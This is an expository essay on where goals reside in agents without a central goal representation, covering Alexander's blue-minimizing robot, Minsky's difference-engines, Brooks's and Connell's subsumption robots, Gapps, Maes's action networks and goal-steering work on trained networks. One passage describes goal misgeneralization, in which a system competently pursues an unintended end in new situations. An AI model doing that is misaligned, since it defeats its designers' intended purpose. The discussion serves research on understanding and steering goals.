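# Where goals live in agents built without a central goal representation

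## What does it mean to have a goal that no part represents?

Some systems reach an outcome because something inside them describes it. A car's navigation program stores the address of the destination and picks the turns that bring the car closer to it. An inner state like this, which describes a desired situation and steers action towards it, is a goal representation. Other systems bring about an outcome quite reliably although nothing inside them describes it. An insect that flies towards a light needs no picture of itself arriving there. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a tendency towards some outcome explains what a system does, whether or not the system represents that outcome. Roboticists, cognitive scientists, philosophers of biology and AI researchers have all had to ask where a system's goal is when no part of the system describes it, and what to do if the goal turns out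 to be the wrong one.

In the LessWrong essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) described an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its short program moves it forward a set distance, sweeps the camera across the scene and computes the image's average red, green and blue values. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the scene that looks blue, and then continues. Someone who watched it for an afternoon would say that its purpose is to eliminate blue things. They might guess that it is a surgical device that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or that a security agency built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

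Suppose the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. When the camera passes over the projector, it registers too little blue for the robot to fire. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot shoots it, to no effect. The robot does the same thing every time it goes through the room. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world would have shot the projector.

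If someone next fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue, the robot neither resists nor corrects for the change afterwards. It fires at yellow objects because they now register as blue. Alexander also considers giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's actions but has no access to its code. The module can learn exactly how a hologram projector works and notice that the robot has started to shoot yellow objects. The laser still fires as before, because the few lines of code that control it don't use anything the module knows.

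Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call the robot a minimizer. It is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it runs a routine and doesn't minimize anything. (In economics, a utility-maximizer picks whichever action leads to the outcome with the highest score.) One could make the label fit by complicating it, to something like minimizing the colour that the present visual system registers as blue, except in holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means bending a formula to fit every data point so that it predicts new ones less well. If anyone had the goal, it was the agency that ordered the robot, and the goal got lost when programmers turned it into code.

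### A machine that does store its goal

By contrast, the word "goal" applies much more easily to a machine that meets three requirements Marvin Minsky set out in *Difference-Engines*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). The machine must contain a description of a desired situation. It must have subagents, small processes that become active when the actual situation differs from the desired one in some particular way. Each subagent must act to reduce the difference that activated it.

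Minsky took the design from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. Minsky (2005), in *Common Sense*, a draft chapter for a later book, describes a simplified version. At every step the program compares its descriptions of the present situation and the wanted one and lists the differences. It takes the most serious difference and applies a technique for reducing differences of that type. If this succeeds, the program moves on to the difference that now looks most serious. If it makes things worse, the program goes back and tries another technique. Every difference becomes a subgoal. In Minsky's example, Joan is in Boston and wants to present a proposal in New York tomorrow, so the 200 miles, the unfinished presentation and the cost of the trip are all differences she has to remove. Simpler systems work in a similar way, such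 as a baby that sweats and stretches out when it is overheated and curls up and shivers when it is cold.

Storing a goal does not make a machine good at reaching it. A plain difference-engine cannot plan several steps ahead, so it cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Minsky thought this limitation led Newell and Simon to move on to other projects.

Alexander's two tests can also be run on a difference-engine whose stored description is "no blue objects in this room". In the hologram test, its first shot leaves the hologram in place. The difference remains, so the machine tries another technique, and with enough techniques it will eventually hit the projector. In the lens test, a difference-engine that relies only on its camera to describe the actual situation will shoot yellow objects, as Alexander's robot does, and stop once none are left. To avoid this, it would need a description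 of the world that included its own camera. The hologram is therefore better evidence than the lens that Alexander's robot holds no goal, because many machines that do hold one would also fail the lens test.

### Three properties that tend to run together

Someone who says a machine has a goal may mean that it behaves as if it aimed at an end, that it stores a description of that end, or that it stores the description in one central place. All three are true of the General Problem Solver, which makes it easy to confuse them.

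A machine can act as if it has a goal without storing a description of that goal. Minsky's example in *Intentions* is Builder, which stacks children's blocks into a tower. If someone takes its blocks away, Builder takes them back, and if someone knocks the tower down, Builder rebuilds it. But it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks. Minsky says Builder has persistence but lacks the other ingredient of a goal, some image or description of a tower. He writes in *Easy Things Are Hard* that he, Seymour Papert and their students got Builder working at MIT in the late 1960s, as a program with parts such as Move, See and Grasp and hundreds of other little programs.

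A machine can also store a description without keeping it in a central place. Engineers have built a swarm of about a thousand small robots that shuffle across a table until they form a shape the user has chosen. Each robot carries the same program and its own copy of a picture of the shape. It works out its position from the distances to its neighbours and checks that position against the picture. No robot directs the others. Removing any one robot leaves the picture in all the others, and changing the picture in one robot would barely alter the shape the swarm forms.

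Minsky allowed a description to be a rough sketch of a future scene, a list of some of its properties, or just one property. By that standard, a thermostat's setting is a goal representation, though a very minimal one. A control engineer could use this to object to Alexander, since the robot's blue threshold looks much like a thermostat's setting, and its laser like the boiler. But a thermostat keeps the boiler on until the room reaches the setting, whereas the robot fires and rolls on regardless of what the shot achieved, and no step in its program compares the result with anything. A small amount of extra code would be enough to give the robot a goal representation in this minimal sense.

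An observer cannot always tell from a machine's behaviour whether it represents a goal. In the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way as the first but works differently inside. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour, and gives a negative score to the existence of blue cells. This robot does store a description of a goal, but the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear which state of the real world the description refers to. Finding the representation may therefore not be enough to determine what the goal is.

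Three kinds of working system challenge these distinctions. A subsumption robot, of the kind Rodney Brooks began building at MIT in the 1980s, runs many small behaviour modules in parallel. Each module connects particular sensor readings to particular actions, and some modules can override others. A blackboard system consists of independent specialist programs, called knowledge sources, that read and write partial solutions on a shared store, the blackboard. A codelet model, which cognitive scientists use to imitate perception and analogy-making, reaches an answer by running a great many very small programs called codelets. The model selects codelets at random, favouring the more urgent ones, and each does one local job when selected.

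All of them can go wrong in a way that researchers who study trained networks call goal misgeneralization. A system's intended goal is the outcome its designers or trainers wanted it to bring about. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that served its intended goal in the original situations competently serves some other end in a new one. Alexander's robot fits this definition when it wears the lens, since it hits yellow objects as accurately as it used to hit blue ones. It doesn't fit in front of the hologram, where it simply fails. The phrase "some other end" is awkward for the robot, which never stored an end.

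### Where the goal could be

A goal may be located in a component. In a difference-engine, for example, one can point to the stored description and say that the goal is there. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this the most promising way to make goal-directedness an objective feature of the world. The processes that biologists and philosophers have called goal-directed include a tadpole growing into a frog, a salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched and a body holding its temperature, and their mechanisms have little in common. Okasha argues that if anything unites them, it is probably an inner representation of the end state that helps to cause the process. This representation need not be conscious. Okasha concedes that some of these processes may lack one, in which case the group would not form a natural kind.

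The goal might instead lie in the interaction of components, none of which holds it alone. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized, a view Okasha discusses and rejects. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent through repeated adjustments. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply a related idea to the loop of sensing and moving. They treat a goal as a transient attractor, a pattern that the loop settles towards for a time.

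Part of the goal may be in the system's surroundings. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles while hunting, and experiments that Okasha describes suggest that they do so by a rule of thumb: at each moment the spider chooses its direction by whether horizontal lines are in view. The detours look planned because the spiders appear to scan the terrain before they set out, and they lose sight of the prey on the way. The rule leads to the prey only because the spider's surroundings are regular in the right way.

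A goal can also belong to the agent's maker, which is where Alexander put the goal of destroying blue things. For organisms, natural selection takes the maker's place, and what selection favoured can differ from what the behaviour responds to. Some freshwater plankton move up and down every day in response to light, but the advantage is probably something that correlates with the light level, such as fewer encounters with predators.

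The last candidate is the observer's description. A ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around the obstacles in its path. Minsky points out in *Intentions* that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert found a way to predict the ball's motion perfectly by treating it, in effect, as a difference-engine that reduces its own energy. Minsky concludes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it.

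Whether a goal has a location matters in practice, because people could read a localized goal before the machine did any harm, and could change it without altering the rest. Alexander's robot complicates this. A programmer can turn it into an apparent red-minimizer with a single edit, swapping "blue" for "red" in the threshold test, even though no goal was stored there, but no edit that small will make the robot shoot projectors.

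Work on trained networks gives some support to the hope that a goal can be read and changed in place. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guides an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. The agent sometimes heads instead for the corner where the cheese was during training. They found eleven channels of the network's internal activity that track the cheese. By raising one value out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a spot they chose, though this didn't work for every spot.

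Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that moved through a grid one step at a time. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probe located the goal square to within two squares on average using activity from one middle layer, even on the largest grids. They then tried an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what that part causes. They copied in activity from a version of the grid in which the goal or the agent stood elsewhere. In these preliminary trials, the model's choice of moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, so altering just the layer the probe had read was not enough.

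## How does a subsumption robot pursue an end?

In most mobile robots of the early 1980s, sensor readings went into a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and the plan went to the motors. The goal has an obvious place in this design, since the planner needs a description of what it is planning for. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead built the control system as a stack of complete behaviours, each running all the way from sensors to motors, and called the design the subsumption architecture.

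Brooks built robots in layers largely for practical reasons. A chain of processing stages does nothing until every stage exists, and changing one stage tends to force changes in its neighbours. A behaviour that keeps a robot from bumping into things is useful by itself. Engineers can debug it on a moving robot, then add the next behaviour on top without changing it again. Brooks listed eight levels of competence to add this way, from avoiding contact with objects, through wandering, exploring and map-making, to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans to suit. By 1986 he had finished the bottom two levels and part of the third.

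### Modules, wires and layers

Each behaviour module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a small number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. In a given state, a module sends a message, changes one of its few variables, tests a condition to pick its next state, or waits for a message to arrive or a delay to run out.

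A module called Avoid shows how little this involves. It waits until it has both a force, representing the combined push of nearby obstacles, and a heading, a direction of travel sent by another module. It then adds the two. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, Avoid ignores it. Otherwise it sends a command towards the motors. Either way, it goes back to waiting.

Messages travel one way along fixed wires, and the receiving module doesn't acknowledge them. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites an unread one. Brooks reports that messages get lost quite often. The modules have no shared memory and no other way of communicating, and no module within a layer is in charge of the rest. If such a robot has a description of its goal, that description must be inside a single module, spread in pieces over several, or in transit on a wire.

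A wire can also interfere with another module's connections by ending on one of its outputs or inputs. At an output, each signal from the wire causes inhibition, so anything the module sends along that line for a set time afterward is lost. At an input, the signal causes suppression, blocking the usual signal and entering the module in its place. A higher layer takes over from a lower one through suppression. The lower layer keeps running as before, and its commands get through again if the higher layer stops sending signals because it is slow, broken or switched off.

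Brooks offered the subsumption architecture as a way to handle several goals at once. A robot may have to reach a place, save power and keep its balance, and the importance of each goal varies with circumstances. In a subsumption robot, every layer works on its own goal all the time. Suppression then determines which layer's command reaches the motors, so no part has to choose a goal beforehand.

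### Allen's three layers

The first robot to work like this was Allen, which stood about 30 inches high and had a ring of twelve sonar range-finders. Most of its modules ran on a separate computer, which communicated with the robot by radio.

Allen's bottom layer avoids obstacles. One module turns the sonar readings into a rough map of the robot's surroundings. Another, Feelforce, treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. When the total force is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and move in its direction. Separately, the Collide module sends a halt signal whenever something is dead ahead, even if the robot is already stationary and the signal has no effect.

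With only this layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people working together could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing in several hours of running, although Brooks admits that the people acting as moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly.

The middle layer makes the robot wander. A module called Wander produces a new random heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid combines this heading with the force from the layer below, and its output suppresses Runaway's commands, so they have no effect. The robot still veers away from obstacles because Avoid's output already includes the force. The halt signal works as before.

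The top layer explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits wandering to keep the robot still and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant the search to use the robot's two cameras, but that part wasn't ready, so a sonar routine was used instead. The search sends a promising corridor to a module called Pathplan as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid, suppressing the random ones from Wander.

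Avoid may change the robot's heading to get it round an obstacle, so the robot often strays from the line Pathplan has set. Another module, Integrate, therefore adds up the movements the robot has actually made, and Pathplan uses the total to work out the next heading. When the robot is close enough to the target, Pathplan stops sending headings and the robot goes back to wandering. When people walked in front of Allen, it took a detour but still reached its target, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

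### Does Allen contain a goal?

Brooks called robots of this kind Creatures and argued that a Creature's purpose is implicit in its layers. He described a Creature as a collection of competing behaviours, to which only an observer imputes central control. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) also claims that the "seemingly goal-directed behavior" of the whole family of robots from the MIT laboratory emerges from simpler behaviours that are not goal-directed.

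Some subsumption robots pursue an end without representing it. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was there. They followed moving objects at a short distance. One behaviour drew the car towards anything that moved, and another stopped it when something was too close ahead. The entire program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and no part of it described following at a distance.

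A later program made a robot follow moving objects using a camera. It switched between two unreliable visual routines. One tracked a blob but often lost it, and the other detected motion but gave noisy output, especially when the robot itself was moving. Using both, the robot followed a black bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and even a grey notebook on a grey carpet. According to Brooks, nothing in the program represented an identifiable object, though to an observer the robot was clearly following one.

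Allen is a more awkward case because of its Pathplan module, which in Brooks's 1986 paper takes a "goal specification" and attempts to reach that goal. Pathplan meets the three requirements that Minsky set for a difference-engine. It contains a description of a desired situation, given as an angle and a distance. It stays active as long as the robot's movements, as Integrate reports them, fall short of that description, and the headings it sends reduce the shortfall. Allen therefore contains a goal representation, though a small one that sits in one of a dozen or so modules and lasts only as long as the trip.

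Unlike Alexander's blue-shooting robot, Allen can make up for a detour, because Pathplan compares the result with the target. But Allen would fail a version of the lens test, because Pathplan tracks movement only by counting the turning of the wheels. If the wheels slip, the count no longer matches the robot's true position, and Pathplan stops when the count is right, even if the robot is in the wrong place. In a simulation with errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and every forward movement, the robot got near its two targets but didn't reach either exactly.

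Brooks's claim about observers holds up better when Allen abandons a target. Errors in the sonar readings sometimes gave Pathplan a target on the far side of a wall. The robot drove up to the wall until the pull of the heading and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, leaving too little force for Avoid to act on, and it stood still. After a few seconds Whenlook, which detects only that the robot has been idle for a while, reset Pathplan and started a new search. An onlooker would say that Allen had tried to get through, realized that it couldn't and picked somewhere else to go, but no module had assessed whether the target was reachable.

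Allen's ends therefore differ in whether they are stored. Pathplan stores the place Allen is heading for. The goal of exploring is not stored anywhere, and Allen explores because Whenlook starts a new search whenever the robot falls idle. Staying clear of obstacles is harder to classify. Runaway acts when the combined push passes a threshold and stops when the push drops, so anyone who counts a thermostat's setting as a minimal goal representation should probably count this threshold too.

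Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007) argues that Brooks's proposal is distinctive because it rejects central control, and that his robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. On Müller's account, people assumed that intelligence requires representation because they assumed that it requires a central controller. Allen's design supports the point about control. Brooks's own wording often fits Müller's reading too: the 1986 paper concludes that a mobile robot needs no central control module, and *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes the repulsive forces in Allen's bottom layer as its "internal representation". On this reading, Brooks was right that nothing in Allen holds a goal for the robot as a whole. But one module plainly has a target of its own, so not all the goals are merely attributed by an observer.

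The point about quantity seems overstated. A traditional planner would have needed a map of the room, the robot's position on it and a route. Allen's top layer uses only an angle, a distance and a running total of movements.

### Herbert fetches a can

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, did a more complicated job with even less of this kind of bookkeeping. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes it as a robot "whose only goal is to collect and return empty soda cans". It worked in an ordinary office with people moving about, and ran more than 40 behaviours on 24 small processors. Fifteen behaviours controlled the arm. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) explains how they worked when they ran on eight processors.

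Connell's one change to the wiring was to replace single messages with continuous signals. In the original scheme, a message that suppressed another module held the shared wire for a fixed time. If the robot finished the action early, the lower module might send its own single command while the wire was still blocked, and the robot would never carry it out. With continuous signals, a module controls the wire for exactly as long as it keeps signalling, and the fixed layout of the wiring determines which of two competing signals takes effect.

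The arm moves the hand up, down, forwards and back in a vertical plane, with the fingers always pointing at the floor. An infrared beam runs between the two fingertips. The tips have contact switches, and the wrist has another switch. Two infrared sensors at the front of the hand send out beams that cross about two inches ahead of it.

To retrieve a can, the robot first scans a 60-degree swath in front of it with a laser, out to about 12 feet. The routine that picks out cans in the scanner's data drives the robot until its arm is lined up in front of one, and the base stops. The arm's modules read the sensors that measure the turning of the wheels, and the arm begins to move once the wheels have been still for a while, without receiving any message about the can.

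A module called ENGARDE lifts the hand from its travelling position to near the top of its reach, then stops sending commands. By default, DESCEND then drives the hand straight down. If the fingertips touch something, BOUNCE sends the hand back up, and SURFACE moves it forward and slightly down until the tips touch again. The hand hops along a table top this way.

When either of the crossed beams detects an object, EXTEND drives the hand forward and continues briefly after the signal disappears. If the object is where the beams cross, OVER takes priority and raises the hand straight up until it is slightly above the top of the can. OVER then stops issuing commands, EXTEND moves the hand forward again, and the can passes between the fingers and breaks the beam there. GRAB closes the fingers whenever something interrupts that beam. At the same time, STOP briefly freezes the arm, because the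 fingers close slowly and a moving hand might overshoot the can.

The hand is now at rest away from its parking place, which triggers two more modules, HOIST and HOME. HOIST lifts the can almost to the top of the arm's workspace and then pulls it straight back so that it doesn't hit the table. HOME then brings the hand to the parking place. Another behaviour blocks all commands to the wheels while the arm is extended. Once the arm is parked, Herbert can drive off, finding its way home with a compass and proximity sensors. To put something down, the robot lowers its hand until the object meets a surface. The wrist switch registers the upward force, and a module called DEPOSIT opens the fingers.

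### Signalling through the world

No module in this sequence sends another a message about what to do next. Connell's maxim was "let the behavior be the interface", meaning that a module should depend on what other modules do to the world and never on their internal workings. Allen's layers had not followed this rule, since Avoid took its force reading from a module in the layer below. Connell thought such borrowing undermined the promise that engineers could add layers freely, because they might have to restructure a working lower behaviour to produce a signal that a higher one needed.

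A stationary arm is the signal for retraction. STOP halts the arm when something enters or leaves the gap between the fingers, and the EDGE module halts it when the hand reaches the far limit of its workspace. HOIST and HOME both respond to the stationary arm.

Connell compares this with an arrangement that uses an internal "desire-to-retract" wire. Every module that requested or carried out retraction would have to connect to that wire, and anyone adding a module would have to know where it ran. With the arm's stillness as the signal, someone who wanted the hand to return after too long away from home would only have to add a module that stops the arm. The wire would also have been a fair candidate for a goal representation, since its state would have stood for an outcome the robot was to bring about. Connell left it out for engineering reasons, and the arm retracts without it. Someone who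 searched only the processors would not find the retraction signal, because it is a state of the arm.

Brooks's claim that Herbert had "absolutely no internal communication" between the modules that generate its behaviour is slightly too strong for the arm that Connell described in 1988. A module called EXCESS, which keeps the grip from becoming too tight, reads the velocity command on its way to the fingers to determine when to release control. The modules also have some memory. EXTEND needs a timer to continue after its signal has gone, and STOP needs one to hold the arm for a moment, but these short timers cannot store a plan for fetching a can.

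The arm controller has no description of a can either. GRAB closes the fingers on anything that breaks the beam, including people's hands, and this causes some of Herbert's mistakes. The can's size is not stored anywhere. OVER and EXTEND together determine how high the hand rises. A taller can stays in the crossed beams for longer, so OVER stays active for longer and the hand goes higher before it moves forward. Both modules work on cans on the floor or on tables of different heights.

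Connell remarks that the many small, separate processors left no place to store a full model of the can and its surroundings. The arm's spatial information consists of seven yes-or-no facts. Four mark off the parking place, and the other three indicate whether the hand has reached the top, inner or outer edge of its workspace.

HOME has a target, the parking place. It registers which way the hand lies from the parking place and moves the hand in the opposite direction until it gets there. EXCESS has a limit on force and relaxes the grip when the force exceeds it. The target and the limit would both count as minimal goal representations, on the same terms as a thermostat's setting. By that standard Herbert represents some goals, but its arm controller does not represent the goal Connell names for the robot, which is to collect a can and bring it back.

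### The module that changed its job

Connell originally designed HOME as a protective reflex, not as part of fetching cans. It was meant to make the robot give up and pull in its arm when the arm reached the limit of its range or got stuck. The arm stops moving in both situations, so Connell made lack of movement the trigger.

The arm also stops when the hand has just closed on a can, because STOP holds it still while the fingers close. HOME therefore pulls the arm in then too, so Connell didn't need to write a separate behaviour for bringing the can back. He added HOIST on top as a refinement, because a hand that heads straight for the parking place is liable to hit the table it has just taken the can from.

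HOME receives the same condition and sends the same commands whether it is rescuing a jammed arm or bringing in a can, so nobody looking at HOME alone could tell which job it is doing. The movement is a retrieval only because STOP has halted the arm and GRAB has closed the fingers on something. This is good evidence that a goal can belong to the interaction of parts.

The modules fit together because Connell noticed that a stopped arm could serve two functions, arranged the sensors so that an ordinary sweep of the hand would carry a can into the beam, and set the priorities in the wiring. Connell knew what the robot was for and tested each addition against that purpose. He used this knowledge to choose the triggers, but did not put a description of it in the modules. With these triggers, the robot collects cans only in surroundings like the ones Connell had in mind, where objects rest on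 more or less flat surfaces and most things that fit between the fingers are worth picking up.

Herbert's lack of a stored sequence is an advantage. If a person puts a can between its fingers, the robot closes its hand and retracts its arm as if it had found the can itself. Brooks explains that the control system has no expectations about what will happen next, so it can take advantage of a lucky event or respond to an approaching obstacle without first detecting that a plan has failed.

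A drawback of this design is that nothing inside the robot checks whether the whole job has succeeded. Brooks concedes that the designer cannot guarantee in advance that small behaviours will combine into the larger one he or she wants, and relies on "expectations without hard proofs". He adds that traditional AI is in a similar position, because its programs depend on rules of thumb to keep their searches manageable.

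## How can such a robot be given a different goal?

Connell found that no single wire in Herbert, his can-collecting robot, could be blocked to stop it picking things up while it kept driving around the office. Blocking a wire, called inhibition, is the obvious way to turn off a behavior in a subsumption robot. But the modules that make up a whole level of competence, such as gripping, sit on different branches of the network, so inhibiting one wire leaves some of them working. For instance, GRAB sends its commands to the fingers and STOP acts on the arm.

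Giving Herbert a new job would be harder still, because an engineer would have to revise every trigger and priority that Connell chose for collecting cans. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat calls a robot taskable if people can change its task without rewriting its control program. From the late 1980s, engineers tried several ways of steering robots built from small reactive modules. Only some of the resulting robots contain a description of their goal while they run.

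### Goals that only the compiler reads

An engineer can write the goal into the source program and leave it out of the robot. Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* describes a language for this called Gapps, which researchers at SRI International used to write navigation programs for a mobile robot. The programmer writes one top-level goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler goals. A compiler turns these into the description of a circuit that takes in processed sensor readings and puts out motor commands.

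Gapps has three basic types of goal: performing an action, making a statement true, and keeping a statement true. Programmers can combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Under a reduction rule, any action that leads to one goal also leads to another. For example, to get to a place, the robot should turn if it isn't facing the place and otherwise move towards it.

Kaelbling gives the harder case of a robot that must end up with both a hammer and a saw. If the tools are in different rooms, the standard programs for fetching each one will clash, because no single movement suits both. The programmer therefore adds a rule for the pair. If the robot has one of the tools, it should keep it and get the other. If it has neither, it should go for whichever is closer.

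The compiler works through the rules until only conditions and actions remain. The finished circuit for the two tools would contain pairs such as "if the hammer is in hand and the saw is to the left, turn left". On every tick, it outputs the action paired with the first condition that holds, which takes a short, fixed amount of time. The circuit still tests whether the hammer is in the robot's hand, because the rule mentions it. But nothing in the circuit marks this as a goal, and a robot built to get rid of hammers could use the same test.

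In a second example, a robot that can talk and push blocks has three goals, in order of priority: it must not crash, it must get a certain block into room 3, and it must not bother people. Usually it pushes the block in silence. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position without hitting a wall, so it asks a person to move the block. The compiler resolved this conflict between goals before the robot was switched on, and the robot only carries out the action attached to the first condition that holds. An onlooker might wrongly think that the robot had weighed the delivery against the disturbance and decided to speak.

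The programmer changes the robot's goal by editing the top-level goal in the source and recompiling. This avoids Connell's difficulty, because someone who deletes gripping from the source doesn't have to trace any wires. But the compiler can only use the rules it has, so a new kind of goal also needs new rules.

Kaelbling showed that, given the rules, the compiled program is correct in a rather weak sense, which is that any action it prescribes leads to the goal. When the goal is to make a statement true, "leads to" means only that the action does not rule out the statement eventually becoming true. Kaelbling wanted to require actual progress but found no good way to define it for every domain, so a robot could meet the definition without ever achieving its goal. Any mistake in the rules is also compiled into the circuit, and the robot has no stored goal to check it against.

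To let someone give the robot orders while it is running, which recompiling doesn't allow, Kaelbling gives it a standing goal of following orders. When a request is pending, the robot pursues the goal that the request encodes, and otherwise it idles. The request can be to move to a given destination or to stop. This robot does contain a goal representation, since its perceptual part stores the destination while the order stands. It can obey only the kinds of orders that the programmer wrote rules for.

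### Goals as a source of activation

Pattie Maes, at MIT, kept the goals in the running machine but gave no module the job of choosing between them. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) introduced networks in which the choice of action emerges as modules raise and lower one another's activation. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) explains the motive. Planners were too slow and took only their goals into account, while reactive robots had no notion of goals and couldn't anticipate the results of their actions.

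Each module in such a network has three lists: the conditions that must hold before it can run, the facts it should make true, and the facts it should make false. PICK-UP-BOARD, for example, needs a board within reach and an empty hand. After it runs, the board is in the hand and neither condition holds any longer.

A fact that the robot observes raises the activation of every module that needs it, and a goal raises the activation of every module that would achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength. A goal that the robot has achieved and should not undo lowers the activation of any module that would undo it.

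A module that can run then passes some activation forward to modules that could run after it. A module that can't run passes activation back to those that could supply its missing conditions. Every module also lowers the activation of any module that would undo one of its own conditions.

The network selects the module with the most activation among those that can run and whose activation is above a threshold, then resets that module's activation to zero. If no module qualifies, the network lowers the threshold by 10 per cent and runs another round (Tyrrell 1993, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*).

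Maes's example is a robot with the goals of sanding a board (strength 40) and spray-painting itself (strength 90). Suppose it has the board in one hand, its other hand is empty, and a paint sprayer is within reach. We can work through a round with three simplified modules and some invented weights. SAND-BOARD needs the board in a hand. PICK-UP-SPRAYER needs an empty hand and a sprayer within reach. SPRAY-SELF needs the sprayer in a hand, so it can't run yet. Let the situation give 20 points to a module whose conditions all hold, let a goal of strength 100 give 50 points, and start every module at zero.

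| Module | Can it run? | From the situation | From the goals | From other modules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAND-BOARD | Yes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| PICK-UP-SPRAYER | Yes | 20 | 0 | 45 | 65 |
| SPRAY-SELF | No | 0 | 45 | 8 | 53 |

PICK-UP-SPRAYER achieves neither goal, but it gets 45 points from SPRAY-SELF, which passes activation back to the module that can supply the sprayer. SPRAY-SELF gets 8 points because the network multiplies forward-flowing activation by the ratio of the two weights, 20 to 50. If the threshold is 35, both of the modules that can run are above it, and the network selects PICK-UP-SPRAYER, so the robot reaches for the sprayer even though it could start sanding at once. If the threshold were 70, neither module would qualify, and the network would lower it to 63 and repeat the process.

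Now suppose someone reduces the strength of the painting goal from 90 to 20, without changing any module or link. SPRAY-SELF gets only 10 points from the goal and passes 10 back, which leaves PICK-UP-SPRAYER with 30. SAND-BOARD still has 40, so the robot sands the board.

The choice of action also depends on the weights given to goals and to observed facts, which Maes calls goal-orientedness and data-orientedness. In the original example, cutting the weight on goals from 50 to 10 reduces PICK-UP-SPRAYER's lead over SAND-BOARD from 25 points to 5. Three other parameters set the starting threshold, the strength of conflicts, and how much activation carries over from earlier rounds. A high threshold slows the network but lets activation spread further before an action is selected, so later steps influence the choice.

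Maes's network represents goals, but they are inputs to the whole network and don't belong to any module. The last step of each round compares all the modules, but only by their activation levels and whether they can run, so it has no access to what the goals are about.

These networks are harder to redirect than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, Maes initially set the five parameters by trial and error, which was very difficult in some cases, and the settings didn't adapt when the task or the surroundings changed. Maes's remedy was a second network of the same kind, whose actions adjust the parameters of the first. Second, the modules have no variables. As *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* explains, a module can't take arbitrary coordinates as a destination, so its designer has to define the target by its relation to the robot, such as "the nearest doorway". A user can easily strengthen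 or weaken a goal, but can add only goals that the modules' lists already have terms for.

### Attila's hormones

Attila was a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long, with 150 sensors and 23 actuators. Brooks intended it to explore a planet for many days without outside commands, recharging from sunlight and shutting itself down overnight. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks took the idea of an activation level from Maes but made the level depend on something like hormones, following a model of how hormones affect behaviour in lobsters.

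Any process on the robot can raise the level of a "condition", such as drowsiness or panic, on a scale from 0 to 15. By default, the level falls by one unit every 12 seconds, so a condition at its maximum reaches zero in three minutes. The conditions determine the levels of "releasers", such as adrenaline, which contribute to the activation of individual behaviours. A behaviour switches on when its activation passes a threshold. For example, after a walk over rough ground, Attila was more likely to become "fearful" when something touched its whisker.

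A scheme like this could have helped with Herbert's gripping. If all the behaviours involved had depended on one releaser, a change in its level could have switched them off together, even when they sat on different branches. Brooks describes the hormone system as a "global repository of state" and stresses that it works without a central controller.

However, the levels are not goal representations, because drowsiness and panic describe the robot's current state rather than a situation it should bring about. They change which of Attila's existing behaviours prevail, so they could not give it a job that none of those behaviours does. Brooks calls taskability "an orthogonal issue" in his evaluation of the system. At that stage the laboratory had written only Attila's behaviours for walking and basic survival, and Brooks thought higher-level ones might need another way of settling conflicts.

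### Putting a planner back on top

Other engineers decided that a robot needed an explicit goal somewhere. Gat, who built one of the resulting systems, describes the complaints about subsumption that led to them. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the architecture, reported in 1991 that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could force them to redesign the whole controller. They also found that a low-level behaviour sometimes ought to override a higher one, which the layering doesn't allow.

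Hartley and Pipitone had little success letting modules communicate through the world, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert could treat a jammed arm and a successful grip alike, but a robot that had to respond differently to them would need some other way to tell them apart.

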